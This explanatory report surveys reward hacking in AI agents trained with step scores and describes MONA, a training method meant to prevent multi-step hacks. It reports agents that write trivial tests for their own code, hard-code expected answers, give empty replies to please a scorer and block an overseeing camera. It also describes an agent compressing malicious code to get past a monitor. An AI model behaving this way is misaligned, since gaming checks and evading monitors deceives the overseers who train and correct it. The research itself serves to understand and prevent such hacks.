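Choudhury found a similar rise and fall with step scores in ALFWorld, the text game of household chores. He trained a scorer on 10,000 attempts and kept updating the agent with it. After 400 updates, the agent's success rate started to drop, eventually going from 82% to 70%, while its average step score on validation tasks kept rising. If he measured success on 134 tasks, as he did for his main results, the drop would be about 16 tasks, a little over twice the standard error. It is probably real, but it comes from a single run.

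He also tried to detect the problem without measuring success, by training several scorers on different parts of the data. Their scores might differ on steps that only one of them overrated. But every scorer's average score rose during training, so comparing them didn't reveal the problem. This is evidence that noise wasn't the only cause, because scorers trained on different attempts should make different random errors. They could still share a systematic error if they start from the same language model or are trained on the same kind of labels.

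According to Choudhury, reward hacking happens when an agent moves too far from the behaviour its scorer learned from, or when the scorer was trained on too few attempts. He used a KL penalty to limit how far the agent moved, and set out to test the effect of training data by comparing scorers trained on 10,000 and 70,000 attempts. The curve he gives is for 10,000 attempts, so it doesn't show whether the larger set would have prevented the fall.

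In his noisy run, described in the previous section, success instead halved early in training and then recovered. Choudhury attributes the fall to noise in the scores, which made the agent unlearn some of what it had learned by imitation. The recovery fits this explanation better than steady exploitation of one error, which would probably have kept success low. But the two runs behaved very differently with the same amount of scorer data, so one training curve is a weak basis for a diagnosis.

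Mixing a reference policy's advantage into the scorer's targets could have steadied the noisy run, as an invented example shows. Suppose the agent's own estimates have a standard error of 0.20. The reference policy's values came from seven times as many attempts, so their standard error would be about 0.076. If the errors are independent, an equal mix has a standard error of √(0.5² × 0.20² + 0.5² × 0.076²) = 0.11, a little over half that of the agent's estimates alone. Mixing keeps the differences between steps the same size if both policies agree about them, but adds a bias where they disagree. That bias may be worth accepting when the noise is this large.

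### A video-editing agent that stopped finishing

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, a study from October 2026, show how step scores can first help an agent and then harm it. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that reads text and images, to edit film trailers. From 49 films and their released trailers, they built 797 tasks of four types:

- Content Selection: pick the shots that belong in one stretch of the trailer from 21 to 36 candidates.
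- Narrative Sequencing: put shuffled shots in the right order.
- Rough Cut: choose where each shot starts and ends.
- Fine Cut: choose the dialogue, music and transitions for a fixed sequence of shots, then render the result.

The untrained agent averaged between 15 and 22 steps for the first three types and 87 for Fine Cut. Each attempt had a limit of 100 steps and limits on the amount of text. The outcome score runs from 0 to 1, and an attempt that leaves no valid answer file gets 0. For Content Selection and Narrative Sequencing, a formula compares the answer with the real trailer. For Fine Cut, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro grades the video against written criteria. The Rough Cut score combines both methods.

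The step scores came from Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general language model that Zhao and colleagues prompted to act as a judge. It is not a scorer trained on preferences for this task. It read up to ten steps at a time, along with their results, and gave each step one of three scores:

- +1 for relevant new information, a verified correction or an edit that advanced the task.
- 0 for routine work.
- −1 for errors and persistent repetition.

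Each step's score was the average of three such judgments.

Each agent made eight attempts at each task. Training added the step advantage, multiplied by a weight λ, to the outcome advantage. The step advantage compares a step only with those at the same position in the other attempts, such as step 30 with other thirtieth steps. One agent trained on outcome reward alone (λ = 0). Another had λ = 0.5 throughout. For a third, λ was 0.5 until update 20, then fell to zero by update 30 and stayed there.

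Each agent trained for 50 updates on 716 tasks. Zhao and colleagues then tested it four times on each of 81 tasks from six other films. The table's Narrative Sequencing score for the fixed weight is calculated from the overall score.

| | Untrained | Outcome reward only | Fixed step weight | Decayed step weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Narrative Sequencing | 0.303 | 0.500 | 0.46 | 0.552 |
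| Rough Cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine Cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| All tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Attempts that hit a limit | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Tool calls per attempt | 61 | 52 | 166 | 100 |

With a fixed weight, 143 of the agent's 324 attempts hit a limit before it finished, compared with one attempt with outcome reward alone. The fixed-weight agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often never gave an answer. On Content Selection it scored 0.482, about the same as it would have scored by selecting every candidate (0.478). After update 30 in training, its outcome scores fell while its step scores kept rising, which is the sign of exploitation.

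Zhao and colleagues suggest that the step scores encouraged useful habits, such as looking at the footage and checking earlier work, but the agent overused them until it ran out of steps. The scoring rules make this plausible. Suppose eight attempts reach step 30. In six of them, the agent inspects new footage and scores 1. In the other two, it writes its answer file, which the judge treats as routine and scores 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so inspecting has a step advantage of +0.54 and writing the answer has one of −1.62. With λ = 0.5, the step score subtracts 0.81 from the total advantage of writing the answer, so training will discourage it unless the outcome advantage is larger than 0.81.

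The rule against repetition was too narrow to prevent this. It applied only when the agent ran the same command and got the same output three steps in a row. An agent that looked at a slightly different frame each time would never trigger it.

Each judgment in this example is defensible, since new footage can be useful and writing a file can be routine. But the judge scored progress without accounting for the step limit. At step 95, the agent may have no time left to finish, so an accurate action value for one more inspection would be much lower than at step 5. A more accurate judge following the same rules might therefore have had the same problem.

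Decaying the weight preserved much of the early benefit. The agent trained with the decayed weight viewed 130 images per attempt, compared with 84 for the agent trained only on outcomes. After update 30, the first agent gained nothing from an inspection unless it led to a better result. An attempt with no answer scored 0, which discouraged every step in it. Over the last ten updates, the average outcome score in training was 0.394 with the decayed weight, 0.356 with outcome reward alone and 0.257 with the fixed weight.

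Nearly nine-tenths of the overall gain over outcome-only training, from 0.413 to 0.447, came from Fine Cut. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because outcome reward treats every step of an attempt alike, so step scores have more to correct when attempts mix good and bad steps. When the same judge labelled the untrained agent's steps, it rated 17% of Fine Cut steps good and 36% bad, compared with at least 43% good and at most 12% bad in each of the other types.

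The gain is less certain than the harm from the fixed weight. Each method had only one training run, and Fine Cut had only 26 test tasks. Two Gemini models supplied the step scores and the Fine Cut outcome scores, so some of the gain may come from preferences the models share. Zhao and colleagues also saw the fixed-weight run go wrong before they chose when to reduce the weight, and they started the decayed run from the fixed-weight run's agent at update 20. The result shows that removing the step scores at a well-chosen time can work, but not how to choose that time in advance.

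More detailed feedback is not always better. Another experiment gave the agent feedback on every token by training it to imitate a frozen copy of itself that had extra information. When that information was the reference answer, the agent scored 0.277 overall, about the same as without training. When it was a suggested next step from Gemini 3.8 Flash, the score fell to 0.044.

### Two mathematics scorers and their different exploits

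*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, May 2026) compares a supervised and an unsupervised scorer with the same architecture. Both score mathematics, where a step is a piece of written reasoning and there is no environment to respond. They started from the same 14-billion-parameter language model and used solutions from the dataset that Lightman and colleagues had labelled, but only the supervised scorer learned from the human labels.

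The unsupervised method relies on a language model's own sense of where a solution first goes wrong. The model reads the solution with a plus sign after each step before step j and a minus sign after step j. The plausibility that the first error is at step j is

S(j) = ln p⁻_j + Σ ln p⁺_t,

where the sum runs over the earlier steps, and p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the model gives to the two signs. Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model gives the plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. An error at step 3 has a plausibility of ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.7 = −0.69. The figure is −1.53 for no error, −1.71 for an error at step 2 and −2.30 for one at step 1, so step 3 is the best guess.

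The model judges about 13 solutions together, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. Reinforcement learning then trains the scorer to choose error positions with high joint plausibility. The scorer could exploit this training by calling every solution correct, or every solution wrong from its first step, because either pattern could have very high joint plausibility. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore penalized batches in which more than roughly three-quarters of the verdicts were of these two kinds.

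The finished scorers were about equally good at choosing among complete solutions. When each picked the best of eight from the same model, average accuracy on three test sets was 60.1% with the unsupervised scorer and 60.0% with the supervised one. But they behaved very differently as training rewards when Gadetsky and colleagues trained three models with each scorer, using three runs per combination and up to 532 iterations.

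| Model in training | With the supervised scorer | With the unsupervised scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed around iteration 30 | Collapsed around iteration 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapsed before iteration 50 | No collapse |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapsed after several hundred iterations | No collapse |

Models trained with the supervised scorer learned to give empty or nearly empty replies, which the scorer rated at about 0.65. In some runs, the model later switched to writing a continuation of the instructions, such as a remark about how to format the answer.

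When trained with the unsupervised scorer, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write one correct step and stop. Asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote that 2n − 7 must be 3 or −3, and stopped. The scorer gave such replies between 0.94 and 0.99. Those scores were reasonable for the step, which was correct. The problem was that training used roughly the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution, so a reply with one safe step could score higher than a complete solution with a single doubtful step.

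To find the source of the difference, Gadetsky and colleagues used the supervised method to train a third scorer on labels produced by the unsupervised one. With this scorer, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write its entire solution as one long step instead of giving empty replies, so the scorer had no separate steps to compare. This suggests that the exploit a model learns depends more on the labels than on the training method, but they ran this test on only one of the three models.

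The unsupervised scorer was also useful as a reward. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% on the three test sets after training on its scores, compared with 43.2% after training on whether final answers were correct. The best-of-eight results did not predict this improvement or the supervised scorer's collapse.

### Keeping the agent close to familiar behaviour

A KL penalty is meant to limit drift, but the evidence shows it isn't enough by itself. Choudhury's over-optimised run had a KL penalty, and so did all of Gadetsky and colleagues' runs.

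The penalty had a weight of only 0.001. In the idealised objective, if the starting model gives empty replies once in a million times, the penalty for switching to them completely is 0.001 × ln 1,000,000 = 0.014, so any larger gain in score would make the switch worthwhile. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty would be 1.38, more than a score between 0 and 1 could offset. But the higher weight would equally discourage a useful behaviour that is just as rare. It also does little against exploits that the agent already uses, such as looking at one more frame.

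Retraining the scorer on fresh attempts also addresses drift, and in Choudhury's main experiment it let the agent improve again after each plateau. Part of that gain may come from having more successful attempts to learn from, rather than from correcting errors the agent had exploited.

How much retraining helps also depends on the source of the labels. If the kettle agent writes "I have checked the price" without checking, its attempts will fail more often, so retraining on outcome-based labels will lower the score for that step. If the labels come from a language model that wrongly labels the step as correct, the retrained scorer will make the same mistake. Wang, Tian and colleagues' survey warns that a scorer and an agent that adapt to each other can develop shared blind spots.

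### More scorer data

More data should help most with noise. Increasing the number of attempts from 10,000 to 70,000 would reduce the standard error of an average by a factor of √7, or about 2.6, if the attempts were spread over the same steps. Gao and colleagues found less over-optimisation with more reward-model data, but they studied single responses. Choudhury's steadier run is only indirect evidence for agents, because its extra attempts came from a different policy.

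More data of the same kind doesn't remove an error that the labels share. Gadetsky and colleagues' two scorers used the same set of solutions, but the one with human labels collapsed sooner, which shows that the amount of data isn't the only factor. Developers can add examples aimed at a known exploit, such as empty replies labelled as failures, but they have to find the exploit first.

### Reducing the weight on step scores

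The video-editing study gives the most direct evidence for reducing the weight over time, because it compared a fixed weight with a decayed one in runs that started from the same agent at update 20. Reducing the weight works only if developers also have an outcome reward to train on. It can't undo damage done before the weight falls or provide step-level feedback afterwards.

*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar schedule in Self-Guide, a method in which the agent scores itself. Before each action, the agent writes a short assessment of its progress. The method converts positive, neutral and negative assessments into rewards of +0.1, 0 and −0.1, and adds their weighted sum to the outcome reward. This creates an obvious exploit, because an agent that writes thirty positive assessments collects 3.0 at full weight, while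 completing the task is typically worth 1.

The weight is therefore zero for the first 40 training steps, so that the agent can learn to assess itself before its assessments count. It rises to 1 by step 50 and falls towards zero between steps 70 and 80. The stated reason for the final reduction is that these rewards are not potential-based, so keeping them could lead the agent to pursue something other than the real task.

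A 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 86.7% of ALFWorld tasks with GRPO alone, 91.4% when it also wrote assessments that earned no reward, and 96.9% with the rewards and the full schedule. On WebShop, the figures were 71.9%, 77.3% and 78.1%. Much of the benefit thus came from writing the assessments. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of lowering the weight at the end.

### Combining the step scores differently

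Taking the minimum of the step scores instead of their sum removes the incentive to take extra steps, but it can also remove the incentive to finish the task. In the earlier example, inspecting a product page earned 0.3 and buying the right kettle earned 1, so a sum favoured ten inspections without a purchase (3) over one inspection and a purchase (1.3). Under a minimum, both attempts score 0.3, so the agent gains nothing from either the extra inspections or the purchase.

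Gadetsky and colleagues took the idea of using the minimum from PURE (Cheng and colleagues, 2025). They report that Cheng and colleagues found that it delays reward hacking but cannot prevent it when the scorer supplies the only reward. The results from Gadetsky and colleagues show that models could still exploit the minimum by stopping early, but not how much it helped, because every run with step scores used it.

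Zhao and colleagues' method, which compares steps at the same position, also avoids rewarding length directly. At each position, the step advantages average zero across the attempts still running, so adding a step brings no reward in itself. The agent's attempts still grew longer, because the steps that postponed the answer scored best. Changing the formula can remove one incentive, but developers still have to examine the complete attempts that score best.

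### Checking true outcomes

Gadetsky and colleagues added a reward for correct final answers on 10% of the training problems, but this did not reliably delay the collapse. In one run with the supervised scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed earlier with this reward than without it. The researchers suggest that a larger share of problems or a different weight might work better. In the video-editing study, every task had an outcome reward from the start, and a fixed step weight of 0.5 still did serious harm.

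Developers can also measure outcomes regularly without training on them, and stop training when success falls. Choudhury notes that this is hard to do at scale. For example, to detect a fall from 82% to 70% success at three standard errors, developers would need about 220 attempts at each of two points in training, and each attempt may take dozens of steps.

Some failures are much easier to detect. If 44% of attempts hit a limit, a sample of 20 will almost certainly include several. In Gadetsky and colleagues' runs, a collapse appeared when replies suddenly got shorter and both the score and the KL divergence jumped. Developers can monitor all of these without knowing any correct answers, although a gradual exploit might not change any of them abruptly.

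The checks are more useful if developers save copies of the agent during training, because they can then go back to one from before the decline. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained with the supervised scorer, the last copies saved before its collapse averaged 45.8% on the three test sets, compared with 43.2% from training on final answers alone. The decayed run in the video-editing study also started from a copy saved during the run that later failed. So a scorer can be useful for part of the training even if the agent eventually exploits it.

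These checks depend on a measure of success that the agent can't influence. A coding agent that rewrites the tests it has to pass will appear to succeed on those tests too. Such an exploit may take several coordinated steps, none of which looks harmful on its own.

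## Limiting how far ahead the agent optimises the scores

A coding agent that writes its own tests can write easy ones so that its later code passes. Whether it learns to do this depends on whether developers reward each step only for its own score or also for the scores of later steps.

In the invented example below, the agent takes two steps. It first turns a user's request into a set of tests, which a judge model scores. It then writes a program, and the program's score is the share of those tests it passes.

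| Tests the agent writes | Score for the tests | Expected score for the program | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Easy | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The agent learns to write thorough tests if training rewards the first step only for its own score, but easy tests if the reward also includes the program's score from the second step. Compared with thorough tests, easy ones lower the first score by 0.2 and raise the second by 0.4. This happens even though the judge correctly ranked the thorough tests above the easy ones.

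Common training methods such as PPO and GRPO do count later rewards. iStar does so too, through its outcome advantage.

### The ordinary and the myopic objective

In January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a training method that removes this benefit. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the step a at history s_i that maximises

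r(s_i, a) + E[Σ γ^(j−i) r(s_j, a_j)],

where the sum runs over all later steps j, and γ discounts later rewards. Myopic optimisation drops the second term and maximises r(s_i, a) alone, which is the same as setting γ to zero.

A purely myopic agent would be useless for most tasks. Searching for red kettles earns nothing by itself, so the agent would have no reason to search. MONA therefore maximises

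r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward, such as 1 for buying the right kettle, and r^A is an approval reward, which is an overseer's advance estimate of the step's usefulness. It can also come from a scorer trained on such estimates. To train a neural network this way, Farquhar and colleagues cut each recorded attempt into single-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward, and apply the usual policy-gradient update.

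In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two sources of an agent's foresight. The reward provides foresight when an overseer gives a higher score to a step that looks useful for later. Optimisation provides it by finding, through trial and error, which early steps lead to high rewards later, whether or not anyone understands why. The MONA method keeps only the first source. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by learning steps that the overseer expected to be useful.

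MONA therefore differs from what people now usually call process supervision. David Lindner, a co-author of the paper, said in a podcast interview (Filan, 2025) that the term often used to mean the same thing as MONA, but that in training reasoning models it now typically means rewarding individual steps while still optimising the sum of the rewards.

### Hacks that take one step and hacks that take several

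Farquhar and colleagues define single-step reward hacking as taking an undesired action that receives a high reward. The kettle agent does this when it writes "I have checked the price" without checking. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward, and that total depends on at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Writing easy tests and then a program that passes only those tests is an example.

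MONA is meant to prevent only multi-step hacks, which Farquhar and colleagues consider more dangerous than single-step ones for three reasons. An agent has more options over several steps than in one. It can use early steps to tamper with the evaluation of later ones. And a long strategy can take it into situations that no overseer has seen before, where people are poor judges of what is good.

The MONA paper states the method's effect as a theorem about control incentives, a concept from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. The concept is defined on a diagram with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. An agent choosing a step has a control incentive on a variable if the arrows lead from the step, through that variable, to a reward that the agent's training objective includes.

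An agent's step affects the state it produces, which in turn affects every later state, and each of these states affects a reward. In ordinary training, the objective counts all of these rewards, so the agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward. Under MONA, the objective for a step counts only that step's immediate reward and approval, so the agent has a control incentive only on these two rewards and on the state the step immediately produces.

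A coding agent trained with MONA thus has no incentive to write easier tests so that its program will pass them, but it does have an incentive to make the tests look good to the judge, even if they aren't. The theorem only covers what the objective rewards, and a trained network may still behave in other ways.

### Easy tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a two-step coding task like the one above. They used 1,149 short Python problems, 649 of them for training. The agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was already good at such problems, so they prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

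In the first step, the agent wrote ten tests. A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored each test for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether the ten tests covered the problem. In the second step, the agent wrote a program. Its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program. The two training methods used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the program's reward.

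The agent earned more reward with ordinary training than with MONA, but it wrote worse programs, as measured by separate, high-quality tests that it never saw. Farquhar and colleagues plotted ten runs of each method, and the difference appeared in all of them.

In the transcripts, the hack was already developing after 300 to 400 training steps. Both agents were writing reasonable programs, but the ordinary agent's tests were narrower than the MONA agent's. One problem was to write a function that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a text. All of the ordinary agent's tests used a single word or an empty string, while the MONA agent's tests included whole sentences.

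After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was hacking openly. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. A correct program would also have passed, but it would have earned 0.016 less because it was eight characters longer. Later in training, the agent repeated one test ten times and wrote a program that always returned the same value.

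It is less clear why the MONA agent didn't write easy tests too. MONA removes the agent's incentive to prefer easy tests but doesn't give it one to avoid them. Filan points out that ten copies of an easy test are all valid and correct, so a judge that rated only validity and correctness would give them full marks.

Lindner answered that if the two kinds of test scored equally, training wouldn't push the agent away from its initial habit of writing varied tests. He also thinks the judge probably gave slightly higher scores to more comprehensive tests, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. He considers this realistic, because a human overseer would also find ten identical tests odd, even without knowing what the agent gains from them. The team didn't run the experiment with a reward for correctness alone, so it's unclear how much of MONA's success depended on these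 slightly higher scores.

### Blocking the camera

In their second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues studied longer plans in a small simulated world called Camera Dropbox. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the attempt when it sees a box go in. The agent gets 1 point for each box in the hole, loses 0.01 per move, and can make at most 50 moves. If it first blocks the camera's view with a box, the attempt continues after one box drops, and the agent can push in the other as well.

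Suppose the intended solution takes 8 moves and the hack takes 20. The intended solution earns 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 and the hack earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80. An agent that optimises the whole attempt will therefore block the camera.

To simulate an overseer, the researchers worked out the best policy under the intended reward, which subtracts 1 for a second box. They used the value of each position under that policy as the overseer's approval. They then added random noise to imitate an overseer with poor foresight, and varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised.

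With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one step at a time pushed in a single box and did not block the camera. As the horizon grew, more agents learned to block it. With noisy approval, one-step agents did the task less reliably, and agents needed a longer horizon to do it well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for good performance but too short for agents to learn the hack. Without approval, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, though they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval.

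In this world, the agent didn't learn to hack if it optimised over fewer steps than the hack required. In a variant with four semi-transparent boxes, the agent had to place one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could optimise without learning to hack. Developers of a real agent wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to use a low estimate.

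A longer horizon also does not always earn more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. In this problem, the first step with the highest immediate reward happens to lead to the best ending.

Another test gave good evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces as well as what the agent tries. The researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA. It unlearned the hack in about as many training steps as an untrained agent needed to learn the task. MONA's success therefore doesn't seem to depend only on approval leading the agent to explore good steps first, so that it never discovers the hack.

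The gridworld favours MONA more than most real tasks would, because the approval came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, under a reward that penalised the second box. An overseer who knew that much could often write a better reward instead. The coding task is the fairer test because its judge had no information about the hack.

### Approval must not depend on what followed

MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on what actually happened after the step. In the example at the start of this section, suppose that the developers compute the approval for the tests by having a model write the program and counting the tests it passes. They would add 0.6 to the score for the thorough tests and 1.0 to the score for the easy ones. The totals are again 1.5 and 1.7, so even an update based on only one step will teach the agent to write easy tests.

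Multi-step hacking can still occur when training optimises a single step, if the approval for that step depends on how a different model finishes the task. On another two-step task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen policy finish each attempt and used the resulting reward as the approval for the first step. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later behaviour, but it learned first steps that led the frozen policy to the undesired, highly rewarded result.

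They list six ways of producing approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the step would help the overseer finish the task | It rejects plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | It gives no credit to good steps that the overseer doesn't understand |
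| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | The forecast may include reward from a hack without revealing it |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| The agent finishes the task for real | This is equivalent to ordinary training |

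They used the second source in the coding task and expect it to be the right choice in many cases. The order is based mostly on an argument about incentives, and they leave testing it in a realistic setting to later work.

This condition rules out many of the scorers described earlier. Choudhury, Setlur and Xi, each with colleagues, train scorers on the results of complete attempts or sampled continuations. Farquhar and colleagues exclude step labels of this kind, citing Math-Shepherd, and their blog post rules out "synthetic process rewards which are reverse-engineered from outcomes". Such scorers fail the condition even though they score a step before the agent takes it, because they were trained on what followed similar steps.

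Choudhury's loop optimises for later rewards even though its update never adds up later scores, because the action values it uses already include those rewards. Improving each step according to the current policy's action values, then re-estimating those values and repeating, is policy iteration, a standard way to maximise total reward. Filan notes that MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again if the approval equals the action value.

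Retraining the scorer on fresh attempts can make this worse. If the agent has begun to write easy tests and the outcome measure counts passed tests, the scorer learns from those attempts to score easy tests highly. Retraining does no harm if the agent can't influence the outcome measure. For example, a scorer trained on the number of red kettles that arrive at the user's door can't learn to reward a hack that only makes the agent's own tests pass.

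Scorers that learn from judgments made in advance, such as Xiong and colleagues' scorer for search agents, come closer to meeting the condition. However, it may be fine for the overseer to see some results. In the comments on the blog post, Shah recommends letting an overseer of a computer-using agent see the screen immediately after each action, because this seems safe and would prevent many simple mistakes.

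### Replacing exact approval with a learned scorer

The gridworld experiments calculated approval exactly, which is impossible for most tasks. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, replaced the exact calculation with a learned scorer. Heath trained two simple classifiers on steps from sampled attempts. One predicts the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability of the hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second, so a step with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 would get 0.5.

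| Training | Hacked | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned scorer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from results that Farquhar and colleagues released, and Heath didn't repeat those runs in full. Those runs used about a million training steps each, while the best run with a learned scorer used 1,536. Most of the new results come from single runs, and Heath discloses using language-model tools to carry out some of the experiments.

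The zero in the last row is therefore weak evidence of safety. Blocking the camera takes several well-chosen moves, and an agent that rarely pushes one box into the hole is unlikely to manage that either. Heath makes the same point and adds that longer training might produce either competence or hacking. Separating the effect of the scorer from that of the short training would require comparing exact approval and ordinary training at the same 1,536 steps.

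MONA is meant to help when nobody can recognise the hack, and even a long, successful run with this scorer would not show whether it does. One of the scorer's two classifiers learned from examples of the hack, so someone had to recognise the hack first.

### Costs and objections

MONA does not prevent hacks within a single step. In the coding task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer. The length penalty removed the benefit of this hack, because a long list of hard-coded answers was penalised more than a real solution. MONA would also have rewarded the video-editing agent's repeated inspections, because each one scored well by itself.

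Farquhar and colleagues reply that single-step hacks are easier to detect and usually do less damage. This depends on the size of a step. If a step is one click, the overseer has little to check, but a step that lasts a day could contain an entire hack. Lindner told Filan that developers should choose the largest step in which the agent can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan they couldn't recover from. Developers would have to run experiments and analyse what the agent might do to find that size.

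A more basic objection, which Richard Ngo made in 2020, is that approval can still reward long-term manipulation because an overseer who imagines the future can be fooled by what they imagine. In the interview, Filan narrows this problem to overseers who correctly foresee an attractive result but miss the improper way the agent would get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the hack's payoff has no reason to approve its first step, and one who foresees the whole plan will reject it. For example, if an agent proposes to set up a company that will pursue a profit target, the overseer might be able to predict that the company will make money but not that it will cheat its customers.

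Lindner agreed that such cases are possible and described them as outcome rewards leaking into the approval. He thought they were unlikely when a person is judging, because someone who can predict the result that well will usually see how it comes about. Neither had evidence on how often real overseers fall into this middle group.

MONA limits performance because the agent gets no credit for a good step whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find it difficult or impossible to learn a move like move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant.

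Filan, who follows computer Go, is less pessimistic about this example. Commentators found the move strange but began to understand it once they saw it, and Lee thought about it for a long time. People need to look about ten moves ahead to understand some of the opening moves that programs discovered, but that is a small part of a game of around 200 moves. He suggests training a Go program on approval from a good amateur player to measure how far the program can surpass its overseer.

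There is a theoretical reason to expect some improvement. If the approval for a step equals the reward an expert would go on to earn from there, an agent that maximises the MONA objective earns at least as much as the expert at every state. This is because the agent always takes the step with the highest approval, which the expert may not do. Lindner compares this to research supervision, where he often recognises a good proposal that he wouldn't have thought of. The result assumes perfectly accurate approval and doesn't establish how large the improvement will be.

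Approval is also expensive to collect, although Lindner says that in some experiments it helped the agent find good first steps sooner and so learn from less data.

MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent won't hack the reward over several steps. The first step of a hack may happen to be the one the overseer rates highest. An agent may also have acquired long-term goals in other ways, and take a step now that commits it to a plan. Training with MONA wouldn't reward the agent for the plan, but might not remove it either.

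Ordinary training doesn't always find a hack that would increase the reward. In one experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including hiding their limits in the amounts they bid, but ended up competing normally, as they did with MONA. The researchers suspect the complicated training setup caused this. Lindner acknowledges that the successful experiments are also artificial, because nobody would build a coding agent that way. He considers realistic tests the most important next step.

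Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. They wrote in 2025 that developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm, and advised them to improve their monitoring first. They make an exception for developers who train against a monitor they don't fully trust and can't accept even rare hidden failures. Ordinary training may then teach the agent to get past the monitor. For example, an agent that sends malicious code might learn to compress it first so that a scanner doesn't recognise it. Under MONA, the agent would have no incentive to compress the code in an earlier step, unless the overseer saw another reason to.
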